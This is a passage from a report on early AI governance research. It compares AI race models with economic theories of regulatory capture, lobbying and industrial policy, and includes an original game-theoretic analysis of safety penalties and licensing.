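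The most ambitious attempt at a political theory was a doctoral thesis in international relations, Leung's *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). It modelled the relations between the state, companies and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints. It focused on what Leung called strategic general purpose technologies, which have many economic uses and also matter to national security. In her account, such a technology goes through three phases: it emerges and shows promise, then it spreads as companies commercialise it, and finally the industry consolidates and the actors fight over control.

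Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, and concluded that it captured much of their history accurately. The state needs companies for the best commercial technology, and both fund research. As the technology matures, they come into conflict because the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge and products to foreign adversaries. For much of the 1990s, for example, American companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, but the government restricted its export.

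She used this pattern to make predictions about AI. Legislation would increasingly constrain AI companies, and the state would press them harder to serve national defence. Some companies would face criticism from the public and their own researchers, while others would willingly sell to the state. Researchers would lose political influence, although recent protests by employees of AI companies had made them appear to be gaining it. The state would control the technology more tightly, using tools such as export controls.

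Leung made these predictions in July 2019, and each could turn out to be wrong. They also differ from what race models offer. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only how careful to be, whereas in Leung's account the state can restrict what a company sells and researchers can refuse to cooperate. Leung also expected legislation to constrain AI companies, while capture theory would predict that companies shape the legislation to suit themselves.

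In a 2020 report for FHI, Cullen O'Keefe examined how national security affects antitrust law, using precedents from American history. In the best-known case, the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the telephone company AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which also did important military work. The Defense Department intervened on AT&T's behalf, and the company kept Western Electric under a 1956 settlement. A company that the military depends on can evidently gain political protection, which matters for AI companies that sell to armed forces. However, the report came out too late to count as a pre-2020 prediction.

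Researchers also brought in ideas from science policy. Brundage, who worked at FHI while finishing his doctorate at Arizona State University, applied to AI the framework of responsible research and innovation. Its supporters want scientists and funders to consider a technology's social effects while they can still change its direction. He found that methods based on the framework had substantial potential for AI.

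Early AI governance thus included work on industrial policy, antitrust and the relations between states and companies. Most of this work concerned what governments do to companies or want from them. Less of it concerned how companies influence governments, although the AT&T case shows that the two are hard to separate.

### The rhetoric of a race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the dangers of both an AI race between countries and talk of one, either of which can exist without the other. They thought the talk had some basis, because industrial research groups were competing for a small number of talented researchers and countries such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI.

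"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" argued that talk of an AI race is harmful even if nobody is racing, because it makes it harder to discuss carefully and inclusively what AI is for. Such talk can also start a race, since a government that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to join in. The paper warned that an actual race could also lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and would make conflict between countries more likely. If somebody wins, power may end up in very few hands. The formal models leave out the dangers of race talk, because their players' beliefs about the race come from the rules of the game and nobody can start a race by talking about it.

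Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding made a related case in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018. They objected to calling competition between the United States and China an arms race, because AI is a general purpose technology, not a weapon, and because the two countries' companies and researchers were closely connected. They argued that if governments assumed one country's gain was always the other's loss, they would damage research that benefited both and make cooperation on safety harder. In the terms of the race models, they were arguing that enmity was lower than politicians believed, and that this belief could raise it.

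In the field's leading text, Dafoe cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the harmful effects of the race framing and asked how far policymakers and the public were already using it. None of these authors said much about who profits from that framing. A company can use the threat of a foreign rival to ask for subsidies or lighter regulation, as some AI companies later did.

### A missing regulator and some advice about mergers

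In *AI arms race*, a 2017 online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reader asked Armstrong what he thought of adding a "government regulator parameter". Armstrong asked for a link to the proposal. The reader supplied one and said that the ideas were not fleshed out yet, and the discussion ended there. A few lines on a forum are limited evidence, but they show that someone had noticed the best-known model lacked a government regulator well before governments began to pass laws on AI.

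Another reader in the same discussion drew a more politically relevant conclusion from the model, writing that if danger comes from having many hostile teams, then "we should hope for a monopoly on AI". This extended the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who had written that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

The advice makes sense within the model, where the only effect of a merger is usually to lower the risk of disaster. In practice, a merged company can also charge higher prices and spend more on lobbying, and it has fewer rivals with a reason to oppose it. If it becomes indispensable to the military, a government may hesitate to break it up, as happened with AT&T. Dafoe listed an oligopolistic world market among the dangers of AI, so two of the field's central texts have conflicting implications for mergers. To choose between them,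 we would need to know whether a company without competitors would use its freedom to improve safety, and whether any regulator could make it do so, but the model cannot answer either question.

### Whom the authors cited

Reference lists are a rough guide to what the authors had read. Five scholars represent the older literature well. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Christopher Freeman, Bengt-Åke Lundvall and Richard Nelson developed the study of national innovation systems in the 1980s and 1990s.

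A manual check found none of the five in the reference list of the 2013 version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper. Its seven entries are all on AI or on information that can be dangerous to spread. The list also omits the economists of patent races, although their models are the most similar to the paper's. The five are also absent from the 118 footnotes of Dafoe's agenda. He does cite economists on inequality, automation, industrial concentration and technology races, so the gap there is specific to regulation and innovation systems.

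The count covers only one race paper and one agenda, so it does not show what the race literature as a whole cited. Askell and colleagues used much more economics than Armstrong and colleagues did. Counting names can also miss ideas that a text discusses. Dafoe discusses strategic-trade theory without citing the economists who developed it, and his footnote on AI nationalism cites a blog post by the investor Ian Hogarth. Contact between the fields can also be absent from a bibliography. Leung thanks the political scientist Pepper Culpepper for assessing her thesis at an interim stage and helping her refine her claims. Culpepper is known for a book on how business wins political fights that the public is not watching, a subject very close to the one the agenda leaves out.

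### Was it reasonable to start with simple models?

There is a good defence of the early models' simplicity, and Armstrong and colleagues gave part of it themselves. In a footnote, they list several ways to refine their model. Teams could have vague information about one another, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, or be unsure how safe their systems are, and the race could unfold over time. They thought the simple version was enough to yield useful insights, and they were right about why competing teams cut precautions. Adding legislatures and lobbyists would have made that mechanism much harder to see.

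The defence is weaker when the model is used to give advice. None of the refinements the paper lists involves politics, yet it ends by suggesting that the model could be useful in planning and regulating AI. An explanation of why developers might hurry can safely leave out lobbying, but anyone deciding whether to allow two laboratories to merge, or who should write their safety standards, has to take it into account.

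Early AI governance researchers had few AI laws to study, and AI laboratories did little business of their own. OpenAI was a non-profit until 2019, and DeepMind had few customers outside Google. In 2018, GovAI described the field as still "in its infancy", and researchers in a new field have to leave most topics for later.

The AI industry was too young to have a record, which excuses the lack of data on AI companies but not the lack of interest in lobbying. Google owned DeepMind and already had one of the largest corporate lobbying operations in Washington. Technology companies had lobbied hard over the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, three months before Dafoe released his agenda. Researchers could also have studied older industries, as Leung did with aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

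Her method took a lot of work, though. The main text of her thesis is more than 290 pages long, while Armstrong and colleagues set out their model in eight. A centre as small as Dafoe's could not have taken on many projects of that size.

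## What would capture theory have predicted about AI companies?

In 2018, most of the tools for predicting how AI companies would treat a future regulator already existed. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists had been studying how industries influence laws, in cases such as oil, trucking, tariffs and chemicals.

### Small groups and large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson asked why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In a group of millions, one person's effort makes no noticeable difference, so hardly anyone tries. But in an industry of five companies, a single company may gain so much from the law that lobbying would be worth the expense even if it acted alone.

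For example, Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more. That was roughly $25 per American, too little to make learning about the policy worthwhile, while refiners had strong reasons to defend it. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of his argument to Olson.

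Race theorists expected only a few laboratories to matter. Olson's reasoning implies that such a small group would organise easily, while the people an unsafe system might harm, who could be almost anyone, would not.

### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler treated regulation as something industries buy from political parties, which need votes and resources such as campaign money. He regarded rules that burden an industry as exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although readers have associated the article with the idea ever since.

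He listed four things an industry may want from the state. The most obvious is a subsidy, but newcomers can claim a share of it, so an industry with political power usually prefers a rule that keeps newcomers out. He used this to explain why refiners sought import quotas instead of cash. An industry also wants the state to hinder substitutes and encourage complements, the products people use with its own. Butter producers, for example, want people to eat less margarine and more bread. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices.

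A licence that only experienced developers could get would keep newcomers out of the AI industry, while a general research subsidy would attract them. An AI model's substitutes include free models from other developers. Its complements include chips, electricity and data, so Stigler's theory implies that AI companies will ask for cheap power and easy access to data, much as airlines supported federal subsidies for airports.

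His most detailed example concerns truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across the country, states had looser limits where many farmers used trucks, where the average rail journey was long and trucks threatened railways less, and where the roads were good. The first two patterns fit a contest between interest groups, but the third could also reflect concern about damage to the highways.

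Stigler's evidence on licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and its members were concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He had somewhat more success comparing occupations with one another, finding that members of unlicensed occupations were more likely to work for businesses than members of licensed ones. Businesses have a reason to oppose licensing that would raise their wage bills. Many AI customers are businesses too. Banks and software companies would notice a licensing rule that made AI more expensive, and could organise against it far more easily than a barber's customers.

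Small companies also tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959 the smallest American refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. This suggests that an AI safety law will probably impose lighter requirements on small developers, contrary to the popular idea that regulation always favours the biggest companies.

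### How much an industry can buy

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why industries rarely get everything they ask for. A politician who helps an industry raise its prices gains the industry's support but loses some consumers' votes. The first small increase loses few votes and later ones lose more, so the politician stops before prices reach the level a monopolist would choose. Peltzman also expected regulators to favour producers in a slump and consumers in a boom. If he was right, AI companies should find it difficult to win favours during an AI boom.

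Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, turned the bargain into a game. Industry groups offer a politician contributions in return for trade protection, and each makes the best offer it can given the others' offers. The politician maximises

*C* + *aW*,

where *C* is total contributions, *W* is the welfare of voters, and *a* is the weight the politician gives to welfare. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a tariff is worth $15 million to an industry but lowers total welfare by $10 million. If *a* is 1, the politician will agree for anything above $10 million. If *a* is 2, the price is $20 million and there is no deal. Another lobby that is willing to pay to stop the tariff would raise the price further.

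Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* and found that American trade protection in 1983 fitted the model's basic predictions. In the version published in 1999, they estimated that the government weighted welfare many times more heavily than contributions. AI companies should therefore find it expensive to buy an obviously harmful rule, and cheaper to persuade officials that the rule they want is good for the public.

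### Power without much lobbying

Companies sometimes get favorable policies with little or no lobbying. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that voters blame the government for a bad economy, so officials need businesses to invest and hire but cannot order them to. Officials may drop a tax or a rule for fear of discouraging investment, even if no lobbyist has mentioned it. A government that expects its economic future to depend on AI would have the same reason to be lenient with frontier developers.

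In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands dealt with hostile takeovers. The subject was technical and won few votes, so politicians tended to leave it to managers and other experts, and the managers usually got what they wanted. When a subject becomes prominent, politicians have to consider how voters will react, and business loses much of this advantage. AI safety in 2018 was technical and obscure, so Culpepper's theory would have predicted that the companies would have the advantage until an accident or a very popular product drew the public's attention.

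### Influence through expertise

Officials who rely on an industry for information may come to see its problems as the industry does. Well before 2020, legal scholars had described two ways this can happen. In Wendy Wagner's account of information capture, companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else in the regulatory process. James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, know them socially or admire their status.

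*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm AI officials with references. The comments are little help in judging what happens in private meetings, which they don't record.

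*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful classification of these channels for AI. It was published too late to count as a prediction, but it shows which older theories seemed relevant to people who knew American AI policy. Companies can try to influence policymakers directly or through intermediaries such as academics and journalists.

| Category | Channels | Examples |
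|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, procedural obstruction | Meeting officials in private; delaying the work of a standards body |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts, private threats, the revolving door | Funding a candidate; hiring former congressional staff |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting, information management, information overload | Defining which risks matter; withholding details of how a model was trained |
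| Cultural capture | Group identity, relationship networks, status | Presenting engineers as the only people who understand AI |
| Indirect capture | Academia, the media, private regulators, public relations | Funding university laboratories; sponsoring media events |

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of them, advocacy in 13, the capture of academia in 10, information management in 9, and status and the media in 7 each. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. These answers are closer to Culpepper's and Kwak's theories than to Grossman and Helpman's market in contributions.

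Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, which is the form of capture that Stigler made famous. One economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a single model could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps newcomers out.

Wei and colleagues interviewed few experts, did not choose them at random, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Their counts show how often experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not believe American AI policy had already been captured.

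*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news reports instead. It found 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but if Culpepper is right, the most successful influence attracts little press coverage.

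### Promises that make a law unnecessary

Companies can also act before legislators do. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, extends the economic theory of regulation to this case. Consumers in the model have to pay to organise and demand a law. If companies reduce pollution voluntarily, they can leave consumers with too little to gain from a campaign, and so escape a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more where membership had grown. A promise that a company makes to avoid a stricter law can therefore still do some good.

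Companies may not keep such promises. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with codes of conduct on safety and the environment. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. They concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since a company can enjoy the reputation of membership while leaving the costly work to others.

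The nuclear inspectorate that OpenAI cited as a model had the backing of a government regulator that could close a plant. An AI company's voluntary pledge has no such backing, so on this evidence it would have been reasonable in 2019 to expect many pledges and uneven compliance. Race researchers would have expected the same. The theories differ on when a company will make or weaken a pledge. According to research on self-regulation, this depends on the threat of a law, while in the race models it depends on the position of rivals.

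### Adding a regulator to the race

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) models the interaction between agencies and companies as a game in order to find rules that best balance innovation with social welfare. To see which companies would want a rule, we can instead add a penalty to the no-information model of Armstrong and colleagues. The following calculations are original to this report.

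As before, *n* companies each choose a safety level *s*, their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, and *e* is their enmity. The winner now also pays a penalty of *f*(1 − *s*), which ranges from zero for a totally safe winner to *f* for one with no precautions. The winner's expected payoff is *s* − *f*(1 − *s*) and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth (*e* + *f*)*s* − *f* more than losing.

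If a company cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The cut also costs it ε(1 + *f*) in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, because its system is more dangerous and its penalty larger. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

[(*e* + *f*)*s* − *f*]/μ = (1 + *f*)/*n*,

so *s* = [*f* + μ(1 + *f*)/*n*]/(*e* + *f*), with a ceiling of 1. When *f* is 0, this is the original formula. For two fully hostile companies and μ = 1, it gives these results:

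| Penalty *f* | Safety | Risk of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |

Whatever the penalty, two identical companies become equally careful, so each still has an even chance of winning. A larger penalty makes the prize more likely to survive. Both companies should therefore want a strict, binding rule that applies to them equally.

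A promise would work less well. Suppose both companies promise a safety level of 0.83 but face no penalty for breaking the promise. If both keep it, each can expect a payoff of about 0.42. If one secretly cuts its safety to 0.71, its expected payoff rises to 0.44 and the other's falls to 0.32.

The companies' support for a penalty depends on several assumptions, including that complying with the rule costs nothing apart from the penalty. A penalty of 1 raises each company's payoff by 0.25, so if reports and inspections cost each company 0.3, both will oppose the rule. If compliance costs A 0.1 and B 0.3, A will campaign for the rule and B against it, even though they are equally capable and careful.

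A lead also divides the companies over the rule. Suppose both know that A starts 0.8 points ahead, while the rest of their capability is random as before. Without a penalty, A's expected payoff is 0.67 and B's is 0.11. With a penalty of 1, A's rises to 0.89 and B's falls to 0.05, because B can no longer make up for its weaker position by hurrying. With a lead of 2 points or more, however, A would win with total safety even without the rule, so any compliance cost would make A oppose it.

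Who suffers from a disaster matters most. In the model so far, a disaster destroys the winner's prize. Suppose instead that outsiders bear all the harm and the winner keeps the prize. With no penalty, both companies skip every precaution, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A penalty of 1 raises their safety to 0.5 but cuts their expected payoff to 0.25. A penalty of 2 makes them completely safe and returns their expected payoff to 0.5, so at best they break even. The public needs the rule more in this case, but the companies have no reason to ask for it.

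### Safety rule or protected rent?

Under the original assumptions, with three companies and no penalty, each company chooses a safety level of 0.33, the risk of disaster is 67%, and each has an expected payoff of 0.11. If a licensing rule keeps the third company out but imposes no safety requirement on the other two, the risk falls to 50% and their expected payoffs rise to 0.25 each.

A race researcher could call this rule a safety measure, because there are fewer competitors and they take more precautions, while Stigler would call it control over entry. Both descriptions fit the numbers, so the two licensed companies could be honest when they say that the rule reduces risk.

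We learn more by letting the companies choose between the licence and a penalty. If all three stay in the race and face a penalty of 1, the risk is only 17% and each company's expected payoff is 0.22. The public would be much safer with the penalty, but the two companies that would get licences slightly prefer the licence, which gives them 0.25. They would do best with both rules, since a penalty of 1 on two companies eliminates the risk and gives each a payoff of 0.5. A law that combines strict tests with a barrier to entry is therefore particularly hard to interpret, and an observer would want to know which part the companies fought for when they could not have both.

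A rule can also become a barrier by accident. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that a law with a fixed threshold for frontier models will cover more companies as the technology improves, and that some of the smaller ones may be unable to comply. A large company might welcome this effect even if it did nothing to produce it.

### Can capture theory explain anything at all?

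A critic can explain an AI company's support for a rule as an attempt to keep out competitors, and its opposition as an attempt to avoid regulation. A theory that fits both positions can't be disproved by either, so it doesn't predict which one a company will take. Economists noticed this problem early. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising account available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it.

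Part of the answer is to estimate who would gain from a rule before looking at who supports it. In the examples above, A's support depends on its compliance costs, its lead and who would suffer from a disaster. Someone who estimates these in advance can make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If A's costs would clearly exceed its gains and A still supports the rule, self-interest doesn't explain its support.

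In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it must give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. In the licensing example, an investigator would have to show that legislators had a safer option, such as the penalty, and that the licensed companies pressed them to reject it.

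Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet for AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. The standard also requires showing intent. If officials weaken a rule because they fear investment will go elsewhere, as Lindblom described, the industry benefits without having done anything. The standard would not count this as capture, even if the public is no better off than it would be under capture.

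Regulators' beliefs can be an alternative explanation. In a reply to Stigler on ProMarket, one contributor argued that industries do not generally acquire regulation, and that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will do good nearly always matter. If so, researchers should ask where those beliefs come from. This explanation is compatible with influence through expertise, since a company may get the rule it wants by convincing officials who are trying to serve the public.

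The absence of a law needs as much scrutiny as a law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Olson and Stigler to argue against new statutes for particular technologies, because companies such as Google and Facebook would probably shape them. That is a fair reading of Stigler, but large companies may also be the ones that want no statute. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture because they appear to serve the companies that make them.

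### Predictions that could separate the theories

Calls for regulation, broken promises and licensing proposals fit either theory, but the two theories predict different answers to the questions in the table. All the sources are from before 2020, so they don't include the penalty model above.

| Question | Capture and lobbying research | Race models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a company that has called for regulation do when a bill would bind it? | It tries to weaken the parts that would cost it money | It keeps supporting the bill if the bill binds every serious rival | Stigler, 1971; Askell and colleagues, 2019 |
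| When do companies weaken their voluntary promises? | When a law becomes less likely | When a rival catches up or does not match the promise | Maxwell and colleagues, 2000; Armstrong and colleagues, 2013; Askell and colleagues, 2019 |
| Which companies resist a costly safety rule most? | Those whose profits it would reduce most, even if they lead the race | Those that are behind, whatever their size | Stigler, 1971; Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 |
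| Do companies support a national law that overrides stricter state laws? | Yes, even if the national law requires very little | Only if the national law restrains their rivals as firmly | Stigler, 1971; Askell and colleagues, 2019 |
| What changes when the public starts paying attention? | Companies lose political fights that they used to win | Nothing, unless customers, courts or regulators punish haste more | Culpepper, 2011; Askell and colleagues, 2019 |
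| How do companies want an agency to enforce a safety law? | Leniently, at least towards themselves | Strictly, so that their rivals cannot cheat | Carpenter and Moss, 2013; Askell and colleagues, 2019 |

Several of these answers depend on inferences that are not in the sources. Stigler does not discuss AI bills or state laws, but if companies seek rules that raise their profits, they should prefer whichever legislature offers rules that cost them less, as food manufacturers did when they went to Congress about Vermont's labels. The answer on resistance to a safety rule relies on Armstrong and colleagues' finding that, with private information, weaker teams take the fewest precautions. A rule that made every team equally careful would therefore require the biggest change from the weaker ones.

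The race models' predictions depend on companies gaining from coming first and losing something when their systems fail. If outsiders bear nearly all the harm, a company can be racing hard and still oppose a rule that would bind every competitor. Its opposition would then count against the optimistic idea that racers want to be restrained, but not against the idea that they are racing.

The question about voluntary promises is probably the easiest to investigate, because companies publish their promises and the dates of any changes. We need cases in which a law became less likely while no rival was catching up, or a rival was catching up while a law remained just as likely. When both changes happen in the same month, the timing fits either explanation. Size and position in the race usually go together, so the most informative companies for the question about resistance are a large one that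 has fallen behind and a small one that leads.

Some of Stigler's predictions have no counterpart in the early race models. His theory suggests that small developers would face lighter regulatory requirements and that AI companies would lobby for cheap electricity and data. If these predictions came true, they would show that his theory covers more of what AI companies do than the race models cover, but the race models could still be right about safety.

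## What would industrial-policy research have predicted about governments?

Research on capture and lobbying mostly concerns what companies want from governments. But governments have aims of their own, such as growth, jobs, military strength and independence from foreign suppliers, and they may try to create an industry before it has any companies to lobby them. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List argued that countries less industrialized than Britain should protect their young industries and help their people learn new technology. By 2018 economists and political scientists had studied many governments that had tried similar policies.

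### Similar science, different results

The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists but got little new technology from them. Cooper's *Soviet and Russian Research, Development and Innovation* describes a research system that had impressive staff and funding for the country's level of development but produced weak results outside parts of the military industry. Soviet leaders tried to fix this by experimenting with how innovation was managed. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a 1981 RAND study, lists five of these experiments, including corporations that combined research and development in one organization. More research money alone could not solve the problem, because a factory manager with an output target had little reason to stop production to install new technology.

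Japanese companies had the opposite experience. After the Second World War they often began with foreign technology and then made better products than its inventors did. Freeman (1982), in *Technological Infrastructure and International Competitiveness*, argued that technology and institutions explained such success better than low prices did. He cited a 1979 report that American television sets failed at least five times as often as Japanese ones. Freeman also explained that few countries catch up because the leaders have moved on by the time a follower has imported current technology and learned to use it well.

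Freeman's draft may contain the first written use of the term "national system of innovation". He applied the idea to Japan in a 1987 book, and *Systems of Innovation* (Soete, Verspagen and ter Weel, 2010) summarises his explanation of the country's economic performance. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) picked strategic industries. Companies used their research departments to absorb foreign technology before they developed their own. Skilled workers and new ways of organising work helped companies introduce new methods. Large industrial groups owned much of their supply chains, so they kept the benefits when a supplier improved its parts.

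Lundvall's 1992 book defined an innovation system broadly, to include what companies learn from everyday production and from their customers. Nelson's 1993 collection of country studies concentrated on the organisations that support formal research. The difference matters for policy because much useful knowledge comes from outside laboratories. The OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) reports a survey in which European computer makers rated their sources of information, giving customers a weight of about 70, universities about 10 and government laboratories about 5.

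Freeman (1995) argued in *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective* that companies still depend on national schools, labour relations, technical institutions and government policy, despite the objection that companies and researchers now work across borders. A more serious problem for prediction is that most of this research advises governments on which policies would help their country, and a government may know this advice and do something else.

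### Why diffusion can matter more than invention

Between 1970 and 1993, according to the OECD, the spread of technology through the economy contributed more to Japanese productivity growth than direct spending on research did. An invention raises productivity only where people use it, and adoption can take decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David gave the example of electric motors in American factories. Around 1900, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, they supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor, and much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

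Companies also fail to adopt technology because they are badly managed or lack information, money or skilled staff. Governments have tried to help with advisory centres for manufacturers, demonstration projects and brokers who match companies with technology. Some countries do much more of this than others. In *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), the economist Henry Ergas contrasted these policies with "mission-oriented" research, in which a central agency sets the goals, usually for a few complex systems. Defence took 54% of the American government's research spending in 1981, 49% of Britain's and 39% of France's, but only 9% of Germany's and 2% of Japan's.

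Lundvall's *Innovation System Research* objected to policies aimed almost entirely at research in high-technology industries. A government that took this approach to AI would fund larger models while hospitals, small manufacturers and its own ministries had nobody who could use them.

Ding later argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rise more by spreading a general purpose technology widely than by dominating the newest industries. His cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could use machine tools in many industries. In the third, Japan captured much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely.

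Ding's book came out too late to count as a forecast, although David and the OECD had published its central observation long before. Its argument also depends on diffusion being slow. If a laboratory could gain a decisive military advantage within 6 to 24 months, as in Dafoe's scenario, excellent engineering schools would not help a rival in time. Ding's theory is also about which countries benefit, rather than how governments behave. A government could behave as a race theorist expects, spend everything on the frontier, and then fall behind for the reason Ding gives.

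### States that build industries

To predict what governments will do, we need a theory of what officials want and can do. Chalmers Johnson offered one in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He described Japan as a developmental state, meaning a state whose main aim is economic growth and whose officials guide private companies towards it. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was small and had a highly educated staff. It could influence who received loans, who could import, and which foreign technologies Japanese companies could license. When IBM wanted to manufacture computers in Japan, MITI withheld permission until the company agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors.

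Such power seems to invite capture. Peter Evans addressed this problem in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries. He argued that officials need close links to industry, or they will not know what is possible and will make plans that nobody can carry out. They also need autonomy, meaning that they are recruited on merit, have secure careers and pursue goals of their own. Without it, officials with close links to industry end up serving the companies. Evans thought South Korea came closest to having both. He also saw that success could undermine the arrangement, because companies that grow strong with government help no longer need to obey.

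In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden explained how South Korea kept its companies under control. The government gave them cheap loans and protection, but they had to meet targets in return, especially for exports, and those that performed badly could lose its support. By this standard, an AI subsidy that has targets and could really be withdrawn fits a developmental state, whereas one without conditions looks more like a favour.

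BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System 1880-1990* describes massive federal spending on technology for defence and related purposes between 1945 and 1989. This spending makes the United States look like a developmental state, even though its politicians often say that government should not pick industries. For example, the military and the space programme bought the entire American output of integrated circuits in 1962, at an average price of $50, according to figures John Tilton published in 1971. By 1968 the price was $2.33, and the military share of output had fallen to 37% because ordinary companies could now afford the circuits.

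Mariana Mazzucato made a similar argument about the iPhone in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), pointing out that public money had supported the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies it relies on. Her examples show that the state took early risks, but they are all successes, and Apple still had to design a phone people wanted. Linda Weiss, in *America Inc.?* (2014), explained why so much of this support is hard to see. American security agencies want the most advanced technology but need commercial companies to produce it, and open industrial policy is unpopular, so they work through contracts, joint ventures and venture-capital funds. On her account, we would expect the American government to support AI companies in the name of security, and to depend on them more as it did so.

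### Favourites and failures

Economists in the public-choice tradition, who assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests like everyone else, were more pessimistic. A government that hands out valuable permits encourages people to spend time and money trying to get them. Anne Krueger estimated in 1974 that such rents, mostly from import licences, were worth about 7% of India's national income. Public-choice economists also argued that officials cannot know which companies will succeed, and that the best-connected companies will get help regardless.

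In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six large U.S. federal attempts to develop commercial technology and judged most of them failures. The Clinch River nuclear reactor is the best example of why. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, when it already looked like a poor investment, but Congress kept funding it until 1983. By then contractors and workers in many places depended on it.

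Even the Japanese case is open to dispute. Richard Beason and David Weinstein compared government support for different industries between 1955 and 1990. They found that a disproportionate share went to slow-growing industries, as one would expect if declining industries had votes and well-organised supporters. They found no sign that support raised productivity. However, figures on loans and subsidies do not fully capture MITI's influence over patents and market entry, and nobody knows how Japan would have done without that influence.

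A government that pays for risky research should have some failures, so a list of them does not settle the argument. How the government responds to failure is more revealing. In Amsden's account, officials withdraw their support, while in Cohen and Noll's, politicians keep spending until the local harm from stopping becomes bearable.

### Competing with subsidies

Governments can also subsidise a company to help it take profits from a foreign competitor. Spencer and Brander modelled this with research subsidies in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983). Their best-known version, published in 1985, uses export subsidies.

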